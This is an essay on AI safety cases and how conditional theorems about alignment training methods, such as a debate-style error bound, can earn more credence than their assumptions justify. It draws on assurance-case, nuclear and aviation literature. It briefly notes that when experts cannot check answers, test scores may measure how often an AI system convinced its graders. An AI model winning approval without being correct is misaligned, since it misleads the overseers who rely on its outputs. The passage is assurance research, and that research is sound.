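# Formal alignment results and unearned credibility in AI safety cases

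## What is a safety case, and what can a theorem add to it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments of this kind about security and other properties. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and military equipment in the United Kingdom have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers have recently begun to do the same. Most of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests, engineering analysis and operating records, but a developer can also offer a mathematical proof. A proof establishes its conclusion only under certain assumptions, so a reader who sees only the conclusion can overestimate what was proved.

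Suppose some researchers study a method for training AI systems to answer research questions. They prove that if (A) training has found a strategy that the system could hardly improve on, (B) the people who grade its answers make no systematic mistakes, and (C) every question breaks down into steps that a person can check, then the system answers at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, such as one in a thousand. A company trains a system by this method and wants its engineers to use it. In the document that justifies the decision, the company writes that the error rate is "proved" to be at most ε, and cites the paper. The proof is correct, but the company doesn't mention A, B and C, and nobody there has checked whether they hold.

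The example is invented, but bounds of this form appear in real work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds its argument around one and lists the bound's conditions.

### Where safety cases come from

Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) traces them to the 1950s, while *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965. Accidents did much to spread the practice. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Privatisation was another reason the railways adopted safety cases, according to *Preventing avoidable harm* (The Clinical Services Journal, 2013). *Should healthcare providers do safety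 cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), which draws on a review of six British industries, reports that in 1996 the Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment.

This came from a change in how British regulators work. Under the older, prescriptive approach, a regulator wrote technical requirements and a company showed that it had met them. Under the goal-based approach, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to show that it has reached it, using whatever argument and evidence suit its system. A developer may therefore submit a theorem as evidence, and since no rule sets how much weight a theorem carries, the regulator has to judge it on its merits.

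After the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Habli and colleagues admit that there is little evidence that safety cases in general do more for safety than the alternatives. AI developers have adopted them anyway. Feakins and colleagues point to the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and to a research agenda that the UK government's AI Security Institute set up in 2024. They complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. In older industries, engineers develop the case from the start of design through to decommissioning, whereas AI safety cases are mostly arguments that a finished system is safe to release.

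### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, gives working definitions of a safety case's parts. A claim is a statement that someone can show to be true or false with appropriate confidence, evidence is the set of facts offered to support it, and an argument explains how those facts bear on the claim. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, using the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation or the closely related Goal Structuring Notation.

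A small diagram of the example company's safety case would have three levels. The top level is the claim that engineers can safely use the AI system to answer research questions. Two narrower claims support it: the system answers wrongly on at most one question in a thousand, and so few wrong answers could not do serious damage before somebody noticed. The bottom level is the evidence. The theorem and a batch of graded test answers support the claim about the error rate, and a study by security staff of what a wrong answer could lead to supports the claim about damage. Arguments connect the levels. To connect the theorem to the error rate, the company would have to explain why a result about a training method applies to this particular system, and it never wrote that argument. Feakins and colleagues found a similar gap in a published template for AI safety cases, where a claim that a system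 poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between.

The top claim needs careful wording too. Hawkins starts from the claim that an insulin pump "is adequately safe for routine use", then cites a document to define each term, specifying which pump is meant, what counts as routine, and what "adequately safe" requires. Without these references, the claim could be read as covering other pumps and other uses.

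A defeater is a possible fact that, if true, would undermine a step or a piece of evidence in the case. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) describes three types, taken from philosophy. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as when an audit finds that the system errs on 3% of questions. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as when some of the graded answers turn out to come from an earlier version. An undercutting defeater attacks the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, the theorem may concern systems trained until they stop improving, when the company stopped training early to save money. Rushby does not find the division very helpful, but it seems more useful for proofs, since nothing can undermine a correct proof as mathematics, and the trouble with one in a safety case nearly always lies in its link to the claim.

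Finding defeaters takes deliberate effort, because people who write a safety case want it to succeed. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore makes searching for defeaters and recording the answers to them part of the case itself. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) sorts real examples into seven broad categories to structure that search. *Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a form for recording each defeater, with spaces for the affected claim, the underlying assumptions, the triggering event and the risk that remains after mitigation.

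### What a theorem contributes

In logical notation, the theorem in the example is

(A and B and C) → (error rate ≤ ε).

The arrow means that the right-hand side is true whenever the left-hand side is. It doesn't show that the left-hand side is true. If the graders make systematic mistakes, the real error rate might be a tenth of ε or a hundred times ε, and the theorem would be correct either way. Establishing the conclusion itself also requires evidence for A, B and C, and that evidence is rarely mathematical. For example, finding out how reliably people grade research answers takes experiments.

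The theorem lets the company replace a claim about the error rate with three claims, A, B and C, which helps when the three are easier to check than the one. If a trustworthy measurement puts the error rate well above ε, the theorem also shows that at least one of A, B and C is false, even before the company knows which. But any support the theorem gives to the claim about the error rate comes from the support for A, B and C together.

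This suggests that a proof is often in the wrong place on the diagram. Buhl and colleagues count proofs as evidence, alongside test results and expert surveys. But their notation also includes deductive decomposition, which breaks a claim into subclaims that logically imply it, and a conditional theorem fits that description better. Drawing the theorem as a decomposition shows A, B and C as claims that still need support, whereas treating it as evidence ends that branch of the argument with nothing beneath it. Buhl and colleagues already do much of this by listing major assumptions as separate claims and leaving an evidence box blank where they have no evidence.

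### Four questions behind one citation

When the company writes "proved", a single word appears to answer four questions:

1. Is the derivation correct?
2. Do the assumptions hold of the real system?
3. Does the formal conclusion mean what the safety claim means?
4. Does the result cover the setting in which people will use the system?

A proof settles whether the derivation is correct, and a computer can often check each step. The other three answers make up the applicability claim, which is that the real system and its setting meet the theorem's assumptions, and that the theorem's conclusion means what the safety case needs it to mean. The proof does not establish this claim.

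Engineers who use formal verification, the practice of proving that a model of a system meets a specification, know this difference well. In *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle*, Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) study Tokeneer, a system that guards the door of a secure area with a card reader and a fingerprint reader. One of its requirements, written in English, lists the credentials the system must hold whenever it unlocks the latch. The researchers built a mathematical model of the system. They then used Isabelle, a program for constructing and checking proofs, to prove that whenever the model's latch goes from locked to unlocked, either the user's card and fingerprint were both valid or the card carried a valid authorisation certificate.

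In Nemouchi and colleagues' assurance case, the English requirement depends on three claims: that the model is faithful to the real system, that the formula is faithful to the English, and that the model satisfies the formula. The proof supports only the third. The other two usually need an informal argument, but Nemouchi and colleagues, whose aim was to demonstrate a tool, state them without arguing for them.

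The argument depends heavily on that informal part. The model treats a fingerprint as a value sent by the fingerprint reader, so the proof doesn't cover whether the hardware would produce the same value from a rubber cast of a finger. The English requirement also provides for an administrator's card with the role of guard. The proof covers only entry by ordinary users, but the claim at the top of the argument is that the system meets the whole requirement. Nemouchi and colleagues also mention that other researchers provoked anomalous behaviour in an existing Tokeneer implementation, which had itself been developed using formal methods, by testing it under conditions beyond those anticipated for it.

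The gap in meaning is likely to be wider for an AI system. The company cares about damage, but the theorem in the example only limits how often answers are wrong. If the company's engineers ask ten thousand questions a week, an error rate of one in a thousand allows ten wrong answers on average, and all ten could be about the security of the company's servers. The setting can also differ from the one in the theorem. A theorem about single answers to single questions does not by itself cover an agent that works unattended for twelve hours and takes thousands of actions, each depending on the ones before.

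Proof can still be useful in a safety case. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) shows a careful way to use it. A machine-checked proof is the only evidence for one goal in the safety case for a self-driving car. The argument ties the proof to a stated operating domain, the conditions in which the car is meant to drive. It also accounts for probability, since the wider safety goal holds only if the car's components violate the proof's assumptions no more often than that goal allows.

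### Why a developer might want theory

Test results are evidence about the real system in the situations the testers tried. A theorem covers every situation its assumptions describe, including ones nobody thought of, but it is about a mathematical object. The two kinds of evidence therefore fail in different ways. Testers may run too few tests or test the wrong version of the software. Rushby adds that the value of testing depends heavily on the oracle, the engineering term for whatever decides whether a result counts as a pass.

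For ordinary software, the oracle might be a specification or a person who can recognize the right answer. The developer of a very capable AI system may have neither. If human experts cannot tell whether the system's answers are correct, then graded test answers measure how often the system convinced the graders. Buhl and colleagues therefore use theory about training, rather than test results, as their central evidence, and they describe their sketch as the first to do so. They hope to show that the training method rewards correct answers even when nobody can check those answers directly.

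One objection is that human judgement enters the training somewhere, so a theorem of this kind needs an assumption like B, which concerns the same judgement that made the tests unreliable. The theorem can still help if people who cannot assess a whole research paper can assess one small step of it, which is why C is on the list. But a developer will most want a theorem when outputs are hardest to check, and a false assumption would also be hardest to notice then.

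### Unearned credibility

Unearned credibility is more confidence in a safety claim than a theorem and the evidence for its assumptions justify. A regulator who reads that an error rate is "proved" may treat it as settled, even though the company in the example has gathered no evidence for A, B or C.

Readers can be misled even if every sentence in the paper and in the company's own document is true. The company's document might say that the researchers proved a bound of ε "under standard assumptions" and that the company used their training method. Both statements would be accurate, but most readers would draw a conclusion that neither supports. This differs from fraud, which requires someone to assert what they know to be false. The researchers in the example stated their conditions, and the company may have understood "proved" as ordinary shorthand. It also differs from an error in the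 proof, because a referee who checked every line would find nothing to correct.

Confidence in a system can be unearned even if the system is safe. Rushby retells Bertrand Russell's story of a person who correctly reads two o'clock from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, and so holds a true belief for a bad reason. Similarly, an AI system's error rate might be well below ε by luck, or for reasons unrelated to the theorem. The company would then have no grounds for expecting the next system to turn out as well.

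According to Sujan and colleagues, Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, held that a safety case should first assure the operators themselves that they have been systematic and thorough. A developer that overrates a theorem therefore misleads itself before it misleads a regulator. The Office for Nuclear Regulation warns that a detailed structure of claims and evidence can create "an illusion of proficiency and rigour" when nobody challenges it. It tells inspectors to ask whether each piece of evidence matches the real-world situation, and whether the case has documented and justified all its relevant assumptions.

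The company could have addressed those questions by writing that the error rate is at most ε if A, B and C hold, that the training records give some support to A, that trials on questions with known answers give some support to B, and that nobody has yet tested C. It would first have had to examine the records and run the trials.

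## How much confidence does a proof justify when its assumptions are uncertain?

The company in the example has a correct proof that its system rarely answers wrongly if certain conditions hold. Suppose it now gathers some evidence for those conditions. Probability theory can be used to calculate how much confidence in the system's safety this evidence and the proof justify. The probabilities are degrees of belief, so a probability of 0.9 for an assumption means that an informed assessor thinks it nine times as likely to be true as false.

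Let S be the claim that the system is safe enough for its stated use, and let H be the claim that all the assumptions hold. Then

P(S) = P(S | H) × P(H) + P(S | not H) × P(not H),

where P(S | H) is the probability that the system is safe if H is true. A valid proof fixes only this factor. It brings P(S | H) up to 1, provided that H includes everything needed to get from the theorem to the safety claim. For the company, that means adding two conditions to A, B and C: (D) so few wrong answers could not do serious damage, and (E) the engineers use the system only in the setting that the theorem covers. H is then the applicability claim, written out as a list. The proof leaves P(H) where it was. It also has no bearing on P(S | not H), the chance that the system is safe anyway.

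Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made the same point about scientific reports on catastrophic risks in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

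According to "Probing the Improbable", an argument can fail because its background theory is inadequate, its model leaves out something important, or its calculation contains a mistake. Checking a proof protects only against mistakes in the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the bomb yielded 15.

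Ord and colleagues also examine the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. One analysis behind it used an argument of about thirty steps to put the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing, far larger than the risk it was supposed to bound. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. It counted the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but the people who approved the collider could not have known that it would be.

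### Five assumptions at 90%

Suppose the company's assessors give each of the assumptions A to E a probability of 0.9. If the five are independent, P(H) is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

Assessors often don't know whether a proof's assumptions are independent, so they can only put bounds on P(H), the probability that all of them hold. For example, a proof might have five assumptions that each fail with probability 0.1. If no two ever fail together, the failure probabilities add up to 0.5, so P(H) is 0.5. If they all fail together or not at all, P(H) is 0.9. Five assumptions that each look fairly solid may therefore have only an even chance of all holding.

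The derivation might also contain an error. If expert referees leave the assessors 98% confident in it, the probability that the derivation is correct and H holds is 0.98 × 0.59, or about 0.58. If the company then pays for a machine-checked version that raises this confidence to 0.9999, the chance of an error falls from one in fifty to one in ten thousand, but the product rises only from about 0.58 to 0.59. If the company instead studied its graders and raised B from 0.9 to 0.99, the product would rise from 0.58 to 0.64, a gain about five times as large.

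Machine checking a derivation that already has a probability of 0.98 can increase the product by only about 2% of its value, because no factor can exceed 1. Checking helps much more when the derivation is in doubt. If the assessors gave a long and unfamiliar proof a probability of only 0.6, checking it would raise the product from 0.35 to 0.59.

These figures are still not P(S), because the system may be safe even if an assumption fails. When the derivation is known to be correct, P(S) is about 0.63 if P(S | not H) is 0.1, and about 0.96 if P(S | not H) is 0.9. Two assessors could agree about the proof and every assumption and still disagree about whether to use the system.

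*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) illustrates how much this neglected term can matter. In a hypothetical example, 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one in ten million chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10% have a chance of one in a hundred. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model accepts a risk of up to about one in a thousand. Strigini suggests "backup claims", weaker claims that engineers can support even if the main one is wrong. If they could show that the bad models have an accident on at most one flight in ten thousand, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in a hundred thousand.

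The company could do something similar by having a person review every answer that affects its servers. Theorists can also help by proving what happens when an assumption nearly holds. For example, if they proved that the error bound only doubles when graders make systematic mistakes on 1% of questions, the theorem would cover some of the cases that now fall under "not H".

### What the theorem buys

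A theorem can break one vague question into several more precise ones, and it can also rule out a whole class of failures if its assumptions hold. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example that an AI system with no external network access cannot exfiltrate sensitive data. An engineer can check for network connections, and if there are none, the argument rules out every leak over the network. The paper also cautions that deductive arguments need stable premises and are rarely sufficient for emergent or probabilistic behaviour. An assumption about a network connection is much easier to keep true than one about what a model learned in training.

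Proof can also make testing more useful. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why testing alone cannot justify the failure rate that regulators demand of airliners, about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. With no other information, software that has run for some time without failing has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing, so engineers would have to test for around 115,000 years. But if they begin with 95% confidence that the software has no critical faults, a failure-free test makes it likely that the software will then run for ten times as long without a critical failure. Formal verification can supply some of that initial confidence, but a theorem whose assumptions hold with probability 0.59 would not supply 95% by itself.

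### Attaching numbers to a whole argument

A full safety case has many more claims than this. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a method for calculating confidence in its top claim from confidence in the claims and evidence below it.

They insist that assessors leave any calculation until last. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, meaning that the subclaims in each step imply the claim above them and that there is good reason to believe every premise. The assessors also look for defeaters, and either refute each one or show that the remaining risk is negligible. If the argument fails either check, its developers have to repair it before the assessors calculate anything.

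The calculation then starts from the evidence. Assessors separate the measurement, such as how much of a program the tests exercised, from the useful claim it is supposed to support, such as that the program contains no unreachable code. They estimate the probability of the useful claim given the measurement, then multiply it by their confidence in the "sideclaim", which states the conditions under which the step is valid. The sideclaim might state, for instance, that the testers measured the compiled program and not the source code.

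Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence upwards in the same way. In their example, confidence is 0.8 in a subclaim, 0.9 in the sideclaim and 0.95 in the inference, so confidence in the claim above is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.684. Where several subclaims support one claim, the calculation depends on how they support it. The table shows Bloomfield and Rushby's results for three subclaims with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

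| How the subclaims support the claim above | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It needs all three; their dependence is unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts (a lower bound) | 0.55 |
| It needs all three; they are independent | Product | 0.612 |
| Each covers a separate share of the possible problems | Average, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| Each addresses the whole problem, and their doubts are independent | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

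The same three numbers can yield anything from 0.55 to 0.997, so picking the wrong row will cause a larger error than misjudging a subclaim by a few points.

A theorem needs all its assumptions, so they belong in the first two rows, or in a chain of conditional probabilities if some depend on others. Averaging would give 0.9 whether there were five assumptions at 0.9 or fifty. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidences or summing doubts for general use, because in a long argument both always make confidence in the top claim very low. But a low number is correct for a conjunction of assumptions, and Bloomfield and Rushby still use the product for subclaims that build on one another and are all required.

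Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied older confidence calculations to a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse. They needed about 99.3% confidence in every part to reach 95% confidence in the fragment's main claim, and they doubted that anyone could achieve this for parts that involve judgements about the future.

Quantifying confidence in an assurance case need not take long if the evidence is quick to judge. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that three existing methods would take between 13 and 26 hours for an argument with about 350 nodes, assuming an average of five minutes for each judgement about evidence. Five minutes may be enough to check that somebody approved a document, but finding out whether graders make systematic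 mistakes could take months.

### When the calculation hides a broken proof

Researchers disagree about whether such numbers deserve trust. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve earlier techniques for NASA. They changed a few details in the proposers' worked examples and got implausible results from nine of the techniques. The other three had no suitable worked example.

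One of their counterexamples concerns formal verification directly. A system has 21 hazards. For each of the first 20, a proof is supposed to show that the designers have eliminated the hazard, and the assessors rate the sufficiency of each proof at 0.8. Two other kinds of evidence give the last hazard a rating of 0.815. The technique, which Ayoub and colleagues proposed, takes the average:

(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.801.

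Now suppose that somebody entered the premises of one proof incorrectly into the theorem prover, so that the proof doesn't show what it was meant to show. Its rating drops to 0.05, and the average becomes

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.765.

The argument still counts as acceptable under the technique because the 19 good proofs offset the worthless one, even though there is now almost no evidence that the designers dealt with one of the hazards.

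Graydon and Holloway then merge the first 19 hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. This ought to make no difference, but the average falls to 0.555. (They print 0.079, apparently because they divided by 21 when only three hazards remained. The slip weakens their claim that the technique would now reject the argument, but the result still depends on how the analyst chose to count hazards.)

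Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would reject the argument before calculating the average, because no assessor would accept the claim about the broken proof as true and the argument would fail the test of logical soundness. They also have a good answer to another counterexample, in which cutting confidence in the completeness of a hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. They treat the list's completeness as a sideclaim and multiply by the confidence in it, so confidence in safety would fall to about 0.1%.

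Their reply to the broken proof works only if somebody has noticed that the premises are wrong. If nobody has, the claim passes the test of soundness, the assessors leave its rating at 0.8, and no formula can correct the rating. The reply also doesn't settle whether the numbers are accurate. Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on those who propose a technique, and ask whether different analysts get similar results from it and whether high confidence goes with fewer accidents. Avoiding the known counterexamples doesn't answer either question.

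The numbers are more useful for comparing parts of an argument than for deciding whether a system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend "what-if" exercises for this reason. For a wide range of starting values, the example company would gain more from studying the graders than from checking the proof again, but the figure of 0.59 depends entirely on five guesses.

### Adding a second argument

A developer can also rely less on a theorem by finding another argument for the same claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that combining alternative arguments can increase confidence by reducing the set of assumptions. Ord and colleagues admire a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider that took this approach to the fear that the machine would create a dangerous black hole. It gave three arguments, each covering some of the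 cases in which the previous one fails. According to the analysis, several physical theories imply that such a black hole would decay almost at once. If it did not decay, it would probably keep an electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If it neither decayed nor kept its charge, cosmic rays would have produced similar black holes that destroyed dense stars, yet astronomers can still see those stars.

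Combining two arguments for a claim can greatly increase confidence in it. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which testing supports a claim with 95% confidence and a separate analysis of the code supports it with 90%. If the doubts about the two arguments are independent, both arguments fail with probability 0.05 × 0.1, which leaves 99.5% confidence in the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose that the assessors are only 90% sure that the arguments are diverse and independent enough, and multiply by 0.9 to get 89.5%.

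Multiplying 0.995 by 0.9 gives about 90%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. That cannot be right if only the independence of the arguments is in doubt. Multiplying by 0.9 amounts to assuming that the claim is false whenever the arguments overlap, but even if they overlap completely, the 95% from testing remains. Including that case gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

Independence matters more when each argument is weak. For two arguments that each give 49% confidence, the formula gives 74%, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the true figure could be as low as 49% if the arguments address the same doubts, or as high as 98% if they address entirely different ones.

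Independence fails when both arguments rely on the same assumption. If engineers test a program against the same specification they used in the proof, for example, a mistake in the specification can undermine both. Suppose the example company backs up its theorem with a batch of test answers graded by the same people. The test argument then needs B and one further assumption at 0.9. The theorem's argument holds with probability 0.59 and the test argument with probability 0.81. If they were independent, at least one would hold with probability 0.92. Because both need B, that probability is only 0.87 if all the other assumptions are independent. Further arguments that depend on the same graders could never raise it above 0.9, the company's confidence in B, but an argument that doesn't depend on them could.

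## Do readers give formal arguments too much weight?

The assessors' figures imply a probability of only about 0.59 that all of the example company's assumptions hold, but a regulator who reads that the error rate is "proved" might be far more confident. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether reviewers overrate theorems in this way. The closest evidence comes from an aircraft accident, experiments on how people judge research, and interviews with engineers who work on safety cases.

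### Starting from the conclusion

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose papers include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). As Hawkins summarises it, one of her main charges is confirmation bias, because the writers of a safety case presume that the system is safe, look for supporting evidence, and tend to ignore evidence against it. She also objects that companies often write the case after finishing the system, when it can no longer influence the design and they are under more pressure to conclude that the system is safe.

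A company that wants to claim a low error rate can search the literature for a proof with a suitable conclusion, and once it finds one, it has little reason to examine the assumptions closely. More such proofs are also becoming available. *The math and the territory*, a forum post about AI systems that write proofs, warns of "false advertising using valid mathematical artifacts".

Engineers disagree about whether the bias also affects people who assess safety cases. In a 2014 mailing-list exchange about *The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae reported Leveson's view that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer from the same bias. In another post on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, the writer notes that some companies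 submit the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and sees no systematic bias in the assessments, though this is one person's impression and bias is hard to see from inside a profession.

There is more agreement about bias among the people who write safety cases. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have shown that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Habli and colleagues reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the claim that companies only ever write them at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

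An assessor can also spend effort on the wrong part of a safety case. Rushby (2010) gives no statistics on this in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, but he reports an experienced practitioner's fear that, where the safety culture is weak, regulators would probe minor details to show their diligence and then accept almost any safety case. Checking every line of a proof could be similarly misplaced effort if the doubtful part is an assumption about the people who graded the answers.

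### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had written the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to Charles Haddon-Cave, who is quoted on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page on *The Nimrod Review*. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that they prepared it between 2001 and 2005 at a cost of £400,000.

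Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork and box-ticking exercise. In November 2004 a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised. In a statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

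The accident shows what can happen when people are already convinced that an aircraft is safe and so have no strong reason to read the document critically. It is not evidence that mathematics misled anyone. Thirty years of flying was real evidence about the aircraft, but it could not show that somebody had dealt with each hazard on the list. An AI developer whose earlier models have caused no trouble could easily read a theorem just as uncritically, as confirmation of something it already believes.

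Critics and supporters of safety cases draw opposite lessons from the loss of XV230. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* states that the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor and described a "culture of paper safety". But in a passage that Hawkins quotes, Haddon-Cave faulted the quality of the safety case, concluding that the aircraft would not have been lost if the case had been prepared with proper skill and care.

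### An equation that meant nothing

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether meaningless mathematics makes research look better. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them said they had a postgraduate degree and experience reading research reports. Each read two abstracts from well-cited papers, one about how foragers in the Torres Strait share food and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications.

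Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence, adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times, gave an equation as part of a mathematical model of "sequential effects". Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for. Participants then rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points higher they rated the abstract with the equation.

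| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

Experience of reading research did not weaken the preference for the equation. People who had read over 100 reports favoured it at least as strongly as people who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson concludes that the preference was absent among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine, but the groups are too small to establish that. The 95% confidence interval for the mathematics and science group, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about −6 to 3, so a small positive effect is possible. For the 16 people with medical degrees, it runs from about −5.5 to 11.5. Eriksson also warns that something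 other than mathematical training might explain the difference between fields.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, and similar experiments have had mixed results. Tal and Wansink reported in 2014 that trivial graphs and a chemical formula made advertisements for a drug more persuasive. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat this result, which was made in 2018 and failed. Discover's *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey* reports that many of Wansink's papers have since been retracted or corrected.

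A better-studied effect concerns neuroscience. Weisberg and colleagues found in 2008 that irrelevant facts about the brain made explanations of psychology more satisfying to non-experts, though not to neuroscientists. *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor) extended this to six fields, with 259 participants rating explanations from −3 to 3. Adding irrelevant detail from a more fundamental science raised the average rating from 1.04 to 1.26. Among participants recruited online, the average rating of bad explanations rose from 0.52 to 0.99, a much larger gain than for good ones. However, the added detail lowered ratings in social science. The experiment did not include mathematics. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar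 experiment in which undergraduates gave their highest ratings to good explanations without added neuroscience.

Some readers therefore probably give credit for technical content that adds nothing, but the average effect is modest. A gain of 4.7 points out of 100 would change a decision only in a borderline case.

### From research abstracts to safety reviews

Eriksson's participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, and nothing depended on their ratings. A reviewer of a safety case may have weeks, can question the developer, and may have to answer for the decision later. The reviewer also judges whether a specific claim about a system is true, which is a narrower question than whether some research is good. These differences suggest that an irrelevant equation would impress a safety reviewer less than it impressed Eriksson's participants.

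But a theorem in a safety case is much harder to dismiss than Eriksson's equation. Anyone who tried to work out what the equation described would have seen that it was nonsense. The company's theorem is correct and concerns the right training method, so a mathematician who studies it will find nothing wrong and may trust it more as a result. A mathematics degree is little help in judging whether the graders make systematic mistakes, because that is a question about people. The training that seems to have protected Eriksson's scientists might therefore protect readers much less here.

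Mathematicians also respond to reputation. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos ran three experiments with undergraduates and research mathematicians. In some situations, both groups found an argument more persuasive when it carried an expert mathematician's name than when it was anonymous. Trusting experts can be sensible, since they make fewer mistakes, but the famous author of a theorem about AI training may know nothing about how a particular company trained its system.

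Wording could sway readers as much as mathematics. Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023) found in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* that statistical language that is ambiguous about cause and effect can make a study seem better and more relevant to policy. "Proved under standard assumptions" is also ambiguous, because readers must guess whether the assumptions hold. Some readers will not look further, because equations put them off. Scientific American's *Scientists They're Just Like Us! They Don't Like Equations Either* discusses a proposal to move technical details into appendices, provided theorists state all their assumptions in the main text. A safety case that cites a theorem in one line instead states only the conclusion and leaves the assumptions in another document.

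An experiment could test the effect of the theorem. Researchers could give experienced reviewers a safety case with some evidence for A, B and C, and ask how confident they are in the error rate. Half the reviewers would see a version that explains in plain words why the three conditions would keep errors rare, and the other half the same explanation presented as a published theorem. If the evidence for A, B and C were equally weak in both versions and the derivation were not in doubt, any extra confidence in the second group would be unearned. Nobody appears to have run such a study. Hobbs tested whether the notation of a safety case influences the structure of its argument, and Graydon and Holloway found that even proponents of confidence calculations seldom test them in controlled experiments.

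### How practitioners judge a safety case

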